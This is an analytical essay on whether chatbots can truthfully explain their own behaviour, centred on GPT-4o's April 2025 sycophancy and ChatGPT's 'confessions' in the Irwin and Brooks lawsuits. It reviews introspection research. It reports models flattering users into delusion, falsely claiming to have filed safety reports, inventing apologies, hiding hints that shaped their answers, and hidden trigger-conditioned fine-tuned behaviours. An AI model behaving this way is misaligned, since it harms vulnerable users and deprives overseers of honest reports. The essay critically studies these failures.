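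ChatGPT could not determine from the log why it had behaved this way. Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, told the Journal that such conversations are rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. This explanation at least addresses training, but it is incomplete because flattery also occurs in common conversations. ChatGPT also had little basis for judging how much it had contributed to Irwin's illness. Irwin's statement that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears is better evidence, as is the diagnosis he received in June, which a psychiatrist described as "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

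That diagnosis appears in Irwin's lawsuit, filed in November 2025. The lawsuit's *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) lists six "critical failures" that ChatGPT admitted to his mother, among them "inadequate risk triage" and "encouraging over-engagement". The lawyers attach what they describe as a copy of that self-assessment, but it seems to be a different document. It is dated 27 July, a week after the Journal quoted from the reply to Gajdosik, and it contains none of the six phrases. It includes a letter to Irwin's therapist that, according to ChatGPT, Irwin himself had requested.

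This second self-report has eight numbered faults and reads as thorough, yet it never mentions faster-than-light travel or Irwin's invention, the "ChronoDrive". It describes superpowers, mantras and supernatural control of the body. ChatGPT may have been summarising a more recent conversation, or something Irwin had just told it. It added a supplement with dated highlights from the chats, and these are hard to reconcile with the rest of the complaint:

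| ChatGPT's summary | The complaint's own account |
|---|---|
| 27 May: Irwin begins to ask whether this is real, and GPT-4o keeps affirming him | Around that date he left a psychiatric unit and was demanding his phone back |
| 10–18 June: he enters a mental health crisis, and the AI fails to enforce a "safety timeout" | The crisis had begun in May, and he was in hospital until 12 June |
| 26–27 July: he returns after a "month-long" break | He had been away from ChatGPT for about two months |

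If the complaint is right about the two months, ChatGPT had no mid-June conversation to summarise. ChatGPT also attributed a list of known risks to OpenAI's "internal publications", which it had no evident way of reading. The supplement identifies the model as GPT-4o, but it is unclear which version wrote the document.

In this second self-report ChatGPT promised, "I will not do it again." The first had made no visible difference to its behaviour, which gives little reason to rely on that promise. On 26 July, at least six days after it had told Irwin's mother, Gajdosik, "That is on me", it greeted Irwin as "you glorious maniac" and assured him that "we absolutely did it". According to the complaint, it was drawing on saved memories, one of which recorded his delusion, the invention of the ChronoDrive, as a major breakthrough.

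### From self-report to admission

News coverage turned ChatGPT's replies into admissions. The Journal's headline said that ChatGPT "admitted" making Irwin's delusions worse, and the article called its explanation "chillingly eloquent". TweakTown went further with the headline *ChatGPT admits it drove an autistic person to mania*. In the reply that both articles quote, ChatGPT wrote only that it had failed to interrupt something that "could resemble" a manic episode, which is a much smaller fault than causing one.

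Some accounts were more careful. Futurism wrote that ChatGPT had "seemingly" admitted its culpability, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, recorded that it had "reportedly acknowledged" its failures. Both still treat the reply as some kind of acknowledgement. The Journal hardly needed the reply, because its reporting included ChatGPT's earlier messages to Irwin, which are better evidence of what went wrong than anything ChatGPT wrote about them later.

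Irwin's lawyers made the self-assessment an exhibit and wrote that ChatGPT admitted its failures "with lucid clarity". ABC News then reported their list of six failures in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025), quoting the word "admitted" from the suit. Readers could easily mistake the reply for two pieces of evidence, because it appeared first as a newspaper's discovery and then as an allegation in court.

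In Brooks's case, Tech Justice Law Project relies on some of ChatGPT's statements about itself and rejects others. A section of its complaint, headed "ChatGPT And OpenAI Acknowledge the Manipulation", quotes the confession at length. A few paragraphs later, the complaint describes ChatGPT's claims about escalating the conversation as made up. This is reasonable because other evidence supports the choice, but it means that the reason to believe the confession is that evidence, not ChatGPT's word.

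The lawyers also claim more than the confession can support. The complaint says that ChatGPT's list of what Brooks had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies, indicates that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his situation. The list shows that the information was in the text ChatGPT received or that ChatGPT guessed well, but not that anyone at OpenAI had read it. Adler's finding is more useful to Brooks on this point. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system.

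Brooks complained to OpenAI's support department, and an agent eventually replied by email that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". That email is closer to an admission by OpenAI than anything ChatGPT wrote, because an employee sent it, although support agents may not know how a model was trained either.

The plaintiffs could also use the self-reports to argue that a safeguard was feasible, whether or not ChatGPT understood its own behaviour. ChatGPT picked out signs of a possible manic episode in her son's messages when Gajdosik asked it a one-line question. OpenAI could presumably have had a model ask a similar question during the conversation, while there was still time to act on the answer. But OpenAI could respond that Gajdosik revealed in her question that something had gone wrong, and that a safeguard would have to find the dangerous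 conversations among a great many harmless ones without that hint.

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February coordination order from the Superior Court of California, includes Irwin's suit. The order deals with procedure, so it doesn't show how much weight a court would give to a chatbot's account of itself.

### Apologies for things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, showed that ChatGPT will confess to things it hasn't done. She got it to apologise for advising her to hire a giraffe and to trade a cow for three beans. It said the cow advice might have been influenced by "a subconscious bias toward narrative archetypes". When she accused it of releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park, it expressed regret and said it was already taking measures, including sending a fleet of robotic ducks to lead them away.

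In both the dinosaur apology and its replies to Brooks, ChatGPT accepted the accusation and then reported corrective steps it had no way to take. A person who receives a serious complaint would normally say what they were doing about it, and ChatGPT wrote what such a person might write.

When Shane made her false complaint about the late radishes, ChatGPT replied that it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice in future. A gardener could easily believe that reply, which answers the objection that ChatGPT may have recognised Shane's stories as jokes and played along.

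Shane concludes that apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are "meaningless". This is right for her own examples, where ChatGPT had no earlier conversation to reflect on, but too strong for Irwin and Brooks, whose chats with it together ran to thousands of messages. Language models are good at summarising text, including their own conversations. Gajdosik had hundreds of pages to read while her son was sick. A summary that pointed her to the worst passages would have helped, even if ChatGPT could not accurately explain why it had written them.

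But a summary of a very long log also has weaknesses. GPT-4o can take in at most 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, or fewer than 100,000 English words. Brooks's conversations ran to more than a million words, so ChatGPT could take in less than a tenth of them at a time, and it did not warn him that it was working from only part of them. The doubtful dates and missing spaceship in Irwin's second self-report look like the result of asking a model for a full history when it has only part of one.

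The question also matters, because "Please self-report what went wrong" assumes that something did. A simple control would be to make a second copy of Irwin's log in which ChatGPT gives sensible replies and urges him to see a doctor, then ask the model Gajdosik's question after each version. If it confessed to the same failures both times, the confession would not be evidence of what was in the log. If it confessed only after the real log, that would be good evidence that it was basing the confession on what it had written. Shane's results are a reason to expect at least some false confessions, but she did not run this comparison.

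Outside OpenAI, the chatbot Grok gave users several incompatible explanations after the social network X briefly suspended its account in August 2025. X gave no official explanation. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok told users that it was suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It also blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs Grok, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok did not know why it had happened. Musk had an interest in playing down the first explanation and offered no details, so his statement doesn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a user who asked Grok only once would have received one explanation, with no sign that there were others.

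### Why people believe them

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told The Wall Street Journal that "we all have a bias to overtrust technology". Flattery may make this worse. The Brooks complaint cites experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The complaint credits this research to OpenAI, but academic researchers carried it out. The experiments suggest that the users most exposed to flattery may also be the most inclined to believe what the model says about it, although they tested advice about personal conflicts and not a model's explanations of itself.

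A confession is also easier to believe than ordinary flattery. People tend to believe someone who admits a fault, because the admission usually harms the person making it. ChatGPT loses nothing by admitting fault, and when an angry or frightened user demands an admission, giving one is the most agreeable reply available.

Expertise only partly protects users from believing ChatGPT's claims about itself. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew when he read the log that ChatGPT could not report itself. But he told Nolan it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left, so he asked the company. Brooks, who had no former colleagues there, wrote to OpenAI's support address and needed several emails to get past the automated replies. A user who believed ChatGPT had already filed a high-severity report would have had no reason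 to email OpenAI.

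## What GPT-4o could have known about the causes

Adler asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT could report itself and learned that it could not. OpenAI's postmortem allows a similar check on what GPT-4o said about its flattery. For each cause that OpenAI or its staff proposed, one can ask where the information was in late April 2025 and whether it could have reached the model.

GPT-4o had access to the system prompt and memory, because both reach the model as text. It had no access to OpenAI's test results and almost none to the changes to the rewards, so whatever it said about those was invention, or nearly so. The last two rows of the table concern why OpenAI missed the problem, not why it arose.

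| Proposed cause | OpenAI's account | Where the information was | Could GPT-4o have reported it? | What its published replies said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs reward | Probably made the flattery worse | OpenAI's records; effects in the weights; public text from 2 May | Not before OpenAI published it, except as a guess | Nothing about clicks, but most people want a "dopamine rush" |
| Weakened primary signal | Let sycophancy grow | OpenAI's records; effects in the weights; public text from 2 May | Not before OpenAI published it, except as a guess | Nothing |
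| Memory | Made sycophancy worse in some cases | Inserted text in the context; data on its effect at OpenAI | The inserted text, yes; its effect, only as a guess | "Session-based memory" affects how it interprets messages |
| System prompt | Part of the fix; one employee blamed it | Context | The wording, yes; its effect, only as a guess | Nothing about matching the user's "vibe" |
| No sycophancy evaluation | A gap in the launch process | OpenAI's records; public text from 2 May | Not before OpenAI published it, except as a guess | Nothing |
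| Good A/B result | The reason for launching | OpenAI's records; public text from 2 May | Not before OpenAI published it, except as a guess | Nothing |

GPT-4o may have said more in conversations that nobody published.

### What training left in the weights

The thumbs reward and the weakened primary signal affected how training set the weights that produced GPT-4o's flattering replies. The weights therefore reflected both changes, but they contained no record of either. Suppose one weight rose by 0.05 during training. The thumbs reward might have raised it by 0.08 while the other signals lowered it by 0.03, or the thumbs reward might have raised it by 0.01 and the other signals by 0.04. The final weight is the same in both cases, and the model stores only that value, not the size of the rise.

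OpenAI has not said how it combines its reward signals, but the usual method adds the scores together before adjusting any weights. If OpenAI used this method, only the total score affected the weights, and finding each signal's contribution would require the training logs.

The claim that the primary signal was weakened also compares two training runs, but GPT-4o wrote its replies with one set of weights and had no copy of the March set to compare them with.

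A model can sometimes recite a document it was trained on, because training makes the document's exact words more likely. Willison describes how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that was not in its system prompt and that Anthropic had apparently used in training. But a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supplies only scores, so it gives the model no text to recite.

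The text GPT-4o did learn from may have misled it about its own behaviour. OpenAI said on 29 April that it teaches its models to apply the principles in the Model Spec, which includes a rule against flattery. GPT-4o was therefore more likely to have learned that rule than anything about the training that undermined it. Knowing the rule might have encouraged denials such as "This isn't just flattery", though a user's wish for a defence would be enough to explain them.

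Researchers can sometimes learn things from a model's internal activity that the model can't report. According to Willison, in May 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one it labelled "sycophantic praise". OpenAI could look for a similar pattern in HH and GG and compare how active it was. That might confirm that HH was the more flattering of the two, but it wouldn't show which reward had made it so. Likewise, when the fine-tuned models describe habits nobody told them about, their descriptions don't show what caused those habits.

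### The instruction to match the user's "vibe"

GPT-4o could have reported the system prompt more easily than any other proposed cause. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but copies from before and after Sunday night's change leaked. The earlier version instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as a conversation went on, to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking," and to converse naturally and show "genuine curiosity". OpenAI replaced this passage with one that began: "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." The new passage also instructed GPT-4o to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

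Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, seemed to confirm on Monday 28 April that the old wording had caused the problem. He wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found "an antidote". Willison compared the leaked texts and at first said the older one had caused the sycophancy. On 30 April OpenAI had still not said whether removing the "vibe" sentence was part of the fix, and Willison wrote that he had decided to believe it was, since OpenAI had not denied it.

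He later wrote in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The 2 May postmortem does not list the prompt among the causes either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI's postmortem also leaves open whether the company changed the prompt in the April update.

An old instruction can't explain a sudden rise in flattery by itself. It could still have contributed if the new weights made GPT-4o follow it more closely, which would be another case of two changes doing harm together. McLaughlin may also have had a different part of the prompt in mind. Even if his "antidote" worked, that would not show that the prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter should reduce flattery whatever caused it. Adler warned in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT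 a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that such an instruction might instead teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious", which could make the flattery harder to notice.

OpenAI could test the prompt with much less work than the rewards, because it would not have to retrain the model. It could run the March and April weights with each of the two prompts and count the flattering replies from all four combinations. If the April weights flattered far more than the March ones under both prompts, the prompt mattered little. If the gap appeared only with the old prompt, McLaughlin had found part of the cause. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

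GPT-4o could have told users that its instructions asked it to match their vibe. That would have been specific, true, and more useful than any explanation it is known to have given, but it would not have explained how the wording affected its behaviour. In *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, Romero (2025) quotes the leaked passage and concedes that he sees no intention to flatter in it. The effect isn't obvious from the wording either, since a model that matched a sceptical user's tone should become more sceptical.

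The long explanations in *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* almost certainly date from before OpenAI replaced the prompt, so the instruction was probably in the context when GPT-4o wrote them. GPT-4o wrote that an upgrade had made it better at recognising a user's "tone and intent". The word "tone" is too common to show that the prompt influenced this answer, but if the prompt did, GPT-4o presented a written instruction as new technology. It also offered a "deeper technical breakdown" of emotional detection models that OpenAI has never mentioned.

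Chris Smith's exchange with GPT-4o on Monday came after the change, and its answers resemble the prompt more closely. The new prompt asked for professionalism and forbade sycophantic flattery. GPT-4o denied being a sycophant and told Smith it was "tuned to be professional, polite, and constructive". It may have been loosely paraphrasing instructions that OpenAI had written the night before. From those instructions it could have learned what OpenAI wanted on Monday, but little about how it had behaved since Thursday. But chatbots often call themselves polite and professional, so the match could be a coincidence.

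OpenAI's staff did not agree on an explanation at first. McLaughlin pointed to the prompt, while Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, according to Georgetown Law. The postmortem later attributed the flattery to a combination of training changes. Staff could be wrong at first, but they had records they could use to check and revise their explanations. GPT-4o had no such records and could revise its answer only if someone gave it new text.

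### What memory put in the context

GPT-4o could also repeat the text of inserted memories, as it did when it explained the "Half Moon Bay" sign to Willison. Lambert guesses that ChatGPT's memory includes key facts about the user, their custom instructions, a search over old conversations and perhaps their recent thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If he is right about the clicks, GPT-4o might have been able to tell a user that they tended to like warm replies, but it could not have learned from the clicks that OpenAI had begun rewarding them in training.

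A memory's effect is harder for the model to report than its contents. A note might record that a user is writing a novel and worries about its quality, but it wouldn't record that the next reply will be kinder as a result. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* predicts that memory makes flattery more effective because it gives the model information about what a particular user would find flattering. This could happen even if none of the text inserted from memory mentioned praise.

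Measuring the memory's effect requires comparing a reply written with it to one written without it, but GPT-4o writes only one of these in any conversation. A user could make the comparison by turning memory off and asking the same question again, preferably several times because replies vary. This would test only the effect of the inserted text, not any flattery the model had learned in training.

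GPT-4o came closest to naming memory as a cause in the first forum post, where it wrote that it often used "session-based memory", so earlier messages affected how it read later ones. This is true of every chatbot that receives the conversation so far, but GPT-4o used it to defend a reply in someone else's conversation.

### Tests on a finished model

OpenAI ran its offline evaluations and A/B test on HH after training it, so the results could not have shaped the weights released to users a few weeks later. OpenAI also had no reason to put the results in the system prompt. HH had answered the test questions and chatted with the staff who found it slightly off, but conversations do not change a model's weights, so the released model had no more information about those chats than an outsider did.

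GPT-4o could have known even less about the missing sycophancy evaluation, because it was something OpenAI's staff had not done. Like many people on X, GPT-4o could have guessed that a company that released such a flattering model had not tested it properly for flattery.

GPT-4o's remark to @___frye about a "little dopamine rush" fits the A/B result that trial users liked HH. It also fits much popular writing about social media, and GPT-4o did not mention a trial or a launch.

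### How GPT-4o could be right without introspection

If GPT-4o had told a user that training on human feedback rewards agreeable answers, it could have learned this from published research. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes a 2022 Anthropic study, which found that such training "does not train away sycophancy and may actively incentivize models to retain it". In 2021, the AI research analyst Ajeya Cotra called models that tell people what they want to hear "sycophants". Both sources appeared years before the June 2024 cutoff for GPT-4o's training data, and a model trained on many discussions of a subject can explain it without using information about its own internal state.

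People with no access to GPT-4o's internals gave the same explanation. In *Are LLMs being prompted/tuned/trained to increase engagement?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone asked why chatbots kept calling their follow-up questions great. Another user replied that people unintentionally give more positive feedback to agreeable models, but added that outsiders don't know whether the flattery in a commercial model comes from fine-tuning, the system prompt or the training data. None of GPT-4o's well-known explanations included this caveat.

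GPT-4o could also have recognised flattery by reading its earlier replies, though Lindsey does not count this as introspection. If a user had asked it to list every unearned compliment, it might have produced a good list. The list would not have revealed the cause, because the replies would look the same whether the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fine-tuning examples or the prompt.

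A user with months of saved chats could in principle have found when the flattery increased by comparing replies from early April with replies from the last week of the month. GPT-4o probably could not make this comparison, because the memory feature seems to have given it a summary of past conversations, not the replies themselves.

Web search could have supplied the most specific answers, but the results depended on the date. On Monday 28 April, GPT-4o could have found McLaughlin's remark and blamed the system prompt, citing an OpenAI employee. A day later, it could have found OpenAI's first post and blamed short-term feedback. It could not have found a description of the thumbs reward and the weakened primary signal until 2 May. HH's weights were the same throughout, so a change from one of these explanations to another would have come entirely from the web.

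The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had almost no chance to find OpenAI's explanation, because the rollback was nearly complete when OpenAI published its first post. If ChatGPT told someone in May that "I" had become sycophantic because of a new reward, the answer most likely came from the restored earlier version, repeating what OpenAI had written about the withdrawn one.

A search could also turn up mistakes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", but OpenAI wrote only that some were more concerned about tone and style. A model that relied on the article would present the testers' own concern as an instruction from the company. Still, an answer with a link is the easiest of the three kinds to check, because the user can open the page and judge the source without relying on the model.

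A correct detail that GPT-4o gave before it was public would be better evidence of introspection. It would have been hard to dismiss, for example, if GPT-4o had told many users on 26 April, in answer to neutral questions, that OpenAI had just started rewarding it for thumbs-up clicks. Even that might have been a good guess, since the buttons are under every reply and OpenAI had mentioned in August 2024 that it was experimenting with user feedback. No published reply from that weekend contains such a detail.

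### "I was trained on human feedback, so I tend to please"

Nobody seems to have published this exact reply from GPT-4o, but it is the most sensible answer the model could have given from general knowledge. It is true of most chatbots, including GPT-4o, and may be all a user needs if they only want to know whether to believe the praise.

As an explanation of what happened that week, it fails, because OpenAI had also trained the March version on human feedback. The earlier example with two reward signals shows the problem. The flattering reply to a bad business plan scored higher only when thumbs carried more than a third of the total weight:

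| Share of weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Trained on human feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.575 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.580 | 0.620 | Yes |

Training pushes the first model towards candour and the second towards flattery. The answer "I was trained on human feedback" would be true of both, but it leaves out the share, which is the difference between them.

The answer also doesn't explain why some models flattered users more than others. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, says in *Personality and Persuasion* that even before the update, GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than o3, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. A user in the forum thread about engagement found GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, fairly balanced. OpenAI almost certainly used human feedback to train those models too.

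It explains the flattery that came before the update better. Mollick describes a steady trend that the update amplified, and training on users' choices between pairs of answers may have caused that trend.

Only something that changed between the March and April versions can explain the rise in flattery. The thumbs reward qualifies if OpenAI is right that it was new. The "vibe" instruction doesn't if it was already in the prompt in March, and neither does OpenAI's wish to be helpful or to keep people using ChatGPT. Memory qualifies only if the update changed its effect.

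Two of ChatGPT's published explanations name a change. One is the "new sensitivity models", which appear in neither of OpenAI's accounts. The other is the broken "spine of data trust", which would have happened in one person's conversations and could not have made ChatGPT flatter anyone else.

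## Experiments on whether models can explain their own behaviour

GPT-4o had no access to OpenAI's training records in April 2025, but its training could still have left it able to describe its own habits. Outsiders can't tell from its published answers whether it had this ability, because they don't know for certain what caused the flattery. Researchers avoid this problem by giving a model a habit and then asking the model about it, so that they know the correct answer and can check the model's answer against it.

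### Habits instilled by training

For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing code with security holes. The examples never described the behaviour, yet the models could often describe it afterwards. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) quotes one such description: "The code I write is insecure."

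*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on smaller open models, using short questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. After the fuller of two versions of the training, the risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, and the model that wrote insecure code did so 82 per cent of the time. Models trained to coax a person into saying a secret word were correct 68 or 72 per cent of the time, depending on the word.

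The researchers got similar results without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The pattern for risk had almost nothing in common with the pattern for insecure code. When they added the risk pattern and asked about code, only about a fifth of the answers counted as self-aware. This is evidence against a general ability to introspect. More probably, whatever made a model more likely to choose risky options also made it more likely to use the word "risk" when it described itself.

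*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows how this could happen. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 500 ordinary questions so that its replies contained particular words from a random list of 50. They then asked the model what its first word would be. It had never seen that question in training, but it had become better at picking the right word from the list.

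A model trained into flattery might likewise tell users, correctly, that it tends to flatter, without having any information about where the habit came from. But flattery is harder to report accurately than risk-taking, because a habit of agreeing with the user can distort the model's answers about itself. When users asked GPT-4o whether it was flattering them, it gave opposite answers to different users on the same weekend.

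Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers, which are harder to get right by luck. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random importance between −100 and +100. The character always picked the option with the higher total:

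*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x* is how much of an attribute the option has, and *w* is the attribute's importance to the character (not one of the weights inside the model). Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth gives floor area an importance of 60 and ceiling height −40. A flat that scores 0.5 for area and 0.1 for height totals 26, and one that scores 0.8 and 0.9 totals 12, so he chooses the smaller flat.

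Both models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the importance values. The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how much each attribute counted. The values were random, so common sense was little help, and the context contained no earlier choices to reread. The table gives the correlation between the importance a model reported and the importance inferred from its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match.

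| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the real values. People asked about their own decisions have reached a correlation of about 0.80 at best. Practice also improved the models' reports about decisions the researchers had not trained them to make. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

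This is the best evidence that GPT-4o could report something true about itself that it had not read. The experiment used the version OpenAI released in August 2024, eight months before the April update. If the ability extended to flattery, GPT-4o might have been able to tell a user roughly how much weight it gave their approval relative to accuracy when it chose a reply.

But the test was easier than the question users asked. Plunkett and colleagues listed the attributes in the prompt, so the models only had to give each one a number, while users who asked GPT-4o why it was flattering them supplied no such list. The researchers also don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices may have taught the models to report the right values as a side effect, just as training on risky choices may have taught others to use the word "risk".

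### Predicting sycophancy

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had earlier tested whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn by studying it. They asked models to predict features of answers they would give, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, about the same as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4 per cent.

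Llama 70B had the same amount of training on GPT-4o's behaviour but predicted it correctly only 36.6 per cent of the time. Llama also predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, at 48.5 per cent against 31.8 per cent, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old.

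The advantage disappeared for sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own sycophantic behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same kind of examples, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. A model can therefore learn to predict its own sycophancy, but another model with enough examples of its behaviour can predict it just as well.

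That result is about changed answers, so it doesn't show whether a model can judge how flattering its own business advice is. Another of their negative results makes this doubtful. When models had to predict features of their longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers suspect that a model makes these predictions by first working out its reply internally, which may be possible for one word but not for a whole review. GPT-4o usually flattered people over several paragraphs, so the same limit may apply.

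### Explanations that describe the wrong process

A model can also answer correctly and then misdescribe how it reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

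Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. The same could easily happen with flattery, since people have also written long explanations of it.

Anthropic also gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, finding steps that would lead to it, and presented them as ordinary reasoning. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts, so it could miss a calculation that took place. But this limitation doesn't account for the backward reasoning, which the researchers did observe.

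Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found a similar problem without looking inside the models. They slipped hints into questions and found that when a hint affected a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention it. A user's opinion can work like such a hint, since a model may adopt it and then give reasons that leave it out. Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies test what models mention unprompted, so a model might still have reported the hint if asked directly.

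Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on their knowledge of grammar. They first measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model found more probable:

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues then asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage. The models answered most grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities.

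The result raises a doubt about *Looking Inward*, whose main comparisons were between quite different models. GPT-4o might predict its own behaviour better than Llama predicts it simply because the two models differ. The result doesn't refute the earlier finding, since Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and judging grammar is very different from a habit such as flattery.

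### Planted thoughts

Lindsey changed models' internal activity directly, adding the pattern for a word such as "bread" while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The pattern was the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" minus its average activity for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injected thought before using the word.

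Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injection in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and neither did Anthropic's other publicly released Claude models. A correct report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of one would lower the probability of an injection only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

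Lindsey had told the models that someone might inject a thought, and the results were much worse without that explanation. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 42 per cent of the time with an injection and 20 per cent without one. Only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the right concept. The questioning of GPT-4o was more like this test, because the people asking didn't know what to tell it to look for.

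Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could tell what it had meant to write. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. Claude normally called it an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if they had injected the pattern for "bread" just before the word. Its answers therefore depended partly on its internal state, not only on the text, but the researchers could make them false by changing that state. Nobody has run a similar test on ChatGPT's statement to Eugene Torres, "I lied."

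Lederman and Mahowald have since questioned what the injection results mean. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to make up an answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in these trials too, even when the researchers offered manipulation of the text as a possible answer. Qwen3-32B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, mostly answering that nobody had interfered. The models may have detected something odd without having any information about what had been done to them.

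This distinction matters for the April update because both the "vibe" instruction and the new weights could have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. If GPT-4o was as poor as these models at distinguishing the influence of the text from influences inside the model, it could not have reported which of the two was making it flatter people. Singh and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, and they think developers could probably train models to make the distinction.

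Post-training seems to matter a great deal to this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that models detect injections best when they reply as a trained assistant, and Lindsey found no net success in models that had only been pre-trained. An update to a model's manner, like the one in April, could therefore also make its self-reports better or worse.

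A state can influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes giving models an internal "pain" state that changed how they behaved. Researchers could detect the state at the point where the answer formed, and could train the models to name it without error. Without that training, reports of the state were no more common than in matched controls, however the models were asked, except in one case where they were 2.2 percentage points more common.

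### Training models to report on themselves

If the model has the information but doesn't report it, developers might train it to do so. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each of 4,760 copies of a model a hidden interest, such as basketball, that appeared only when a message contained a secret code. They used all but 100 of the copies to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe how fine-tuning has changed it.

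On the remaining 100 copies, the adapter's answers about the hidden interest scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. When simply asked what topic they had been trained on, the copies scored 1.21. That low score suggests that the untrained self-descriptions in Betley and colleagues' study may not extend to habits that appear only under special conditions. But the adapter generalised badly. Goel and colleagues trained another one to summarise news that models had learned, and neither adapter was much use for the other's task.

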